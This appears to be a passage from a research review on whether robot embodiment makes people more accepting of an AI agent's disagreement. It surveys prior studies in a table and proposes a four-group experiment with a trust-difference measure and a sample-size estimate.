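No experiment described here has shown that people respond better to a robot's disagreement when it comes from the robot's body. The closest, by Takayama, Groom and Nass (2009), hints at the opposite. Jeong and Hoffman report that people in that study felt more positive about a robot when its disagreements came from a box separate from its body.

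| Study | What people encountered | Source of the agent's words | What the agent objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues | A voice | Live language model | Opinions about feminism |
| Wang and colleagues | A speaking avatar and a text agent | Live language model | Very little |
| Georgia Tech | Humanlike and robotic agents | Not stated | Trivia answers and moral choices |
| Jackson and colleagues | Videos of a robot | Script | Improper requests |
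| Jackson and Williams | Videos of a robot | Script | A request to steal |
| Mott and colleagues, in person | A robot in the room | Script | Improper requests |
| Mott and colleagues, online | Videos of a robot | Script | Improper requests |
| Kuzmenko and Shvai | Written scenes | Script | Dangerous orders |

None of these studies put people in a room with a robot that ran on a live language model and disputed their beliefs. In *Does Embodiment Still Matter?*, Biswas and Murray (2025) compared a Pepper robot with a laptop agent running the same language model, but they studied people's general experience, not their response to disagreement.

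An experiment to isolate the effect would begin by finding a misconception that each participant holds. A language model would write one reply endorsing it and one correcting it, before anyone decided how to deliver them. Participants would then receive one of the two replies, as text or from a robot. The words would be the same in both forms, and so would the task. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = (T_{\text{robot, corrects}} - T_{\text{robot, agrees}}) - (T_{\text{text, corrects}} - T_{\text{text, agrees}})$$

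where $T$ is average trust. If correcting people costs a text agent 0.6 points of trust and a robot only 0.2, $\Delta$ is 0.4, and the robot has made disagreement more acceptable. Simply finding that people trust the robot more would not show this, since they might trust it more whatever it said.

The experiment would need about 350 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a $\Delta$ of 0.3 standard deviations. A robot adds a voice, a face and a physical presence at once. Also testing a voice alone and an on-screen avatar would help to separate their effects, but would require four more groups.

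As in a trial of tutors, the researchers should also test beliefs again later and include some people whose answers were right. A second study could use live conversation. People may talk differently to a robot and so draw different replies, so the researchers would also need to count how often each version gave way.
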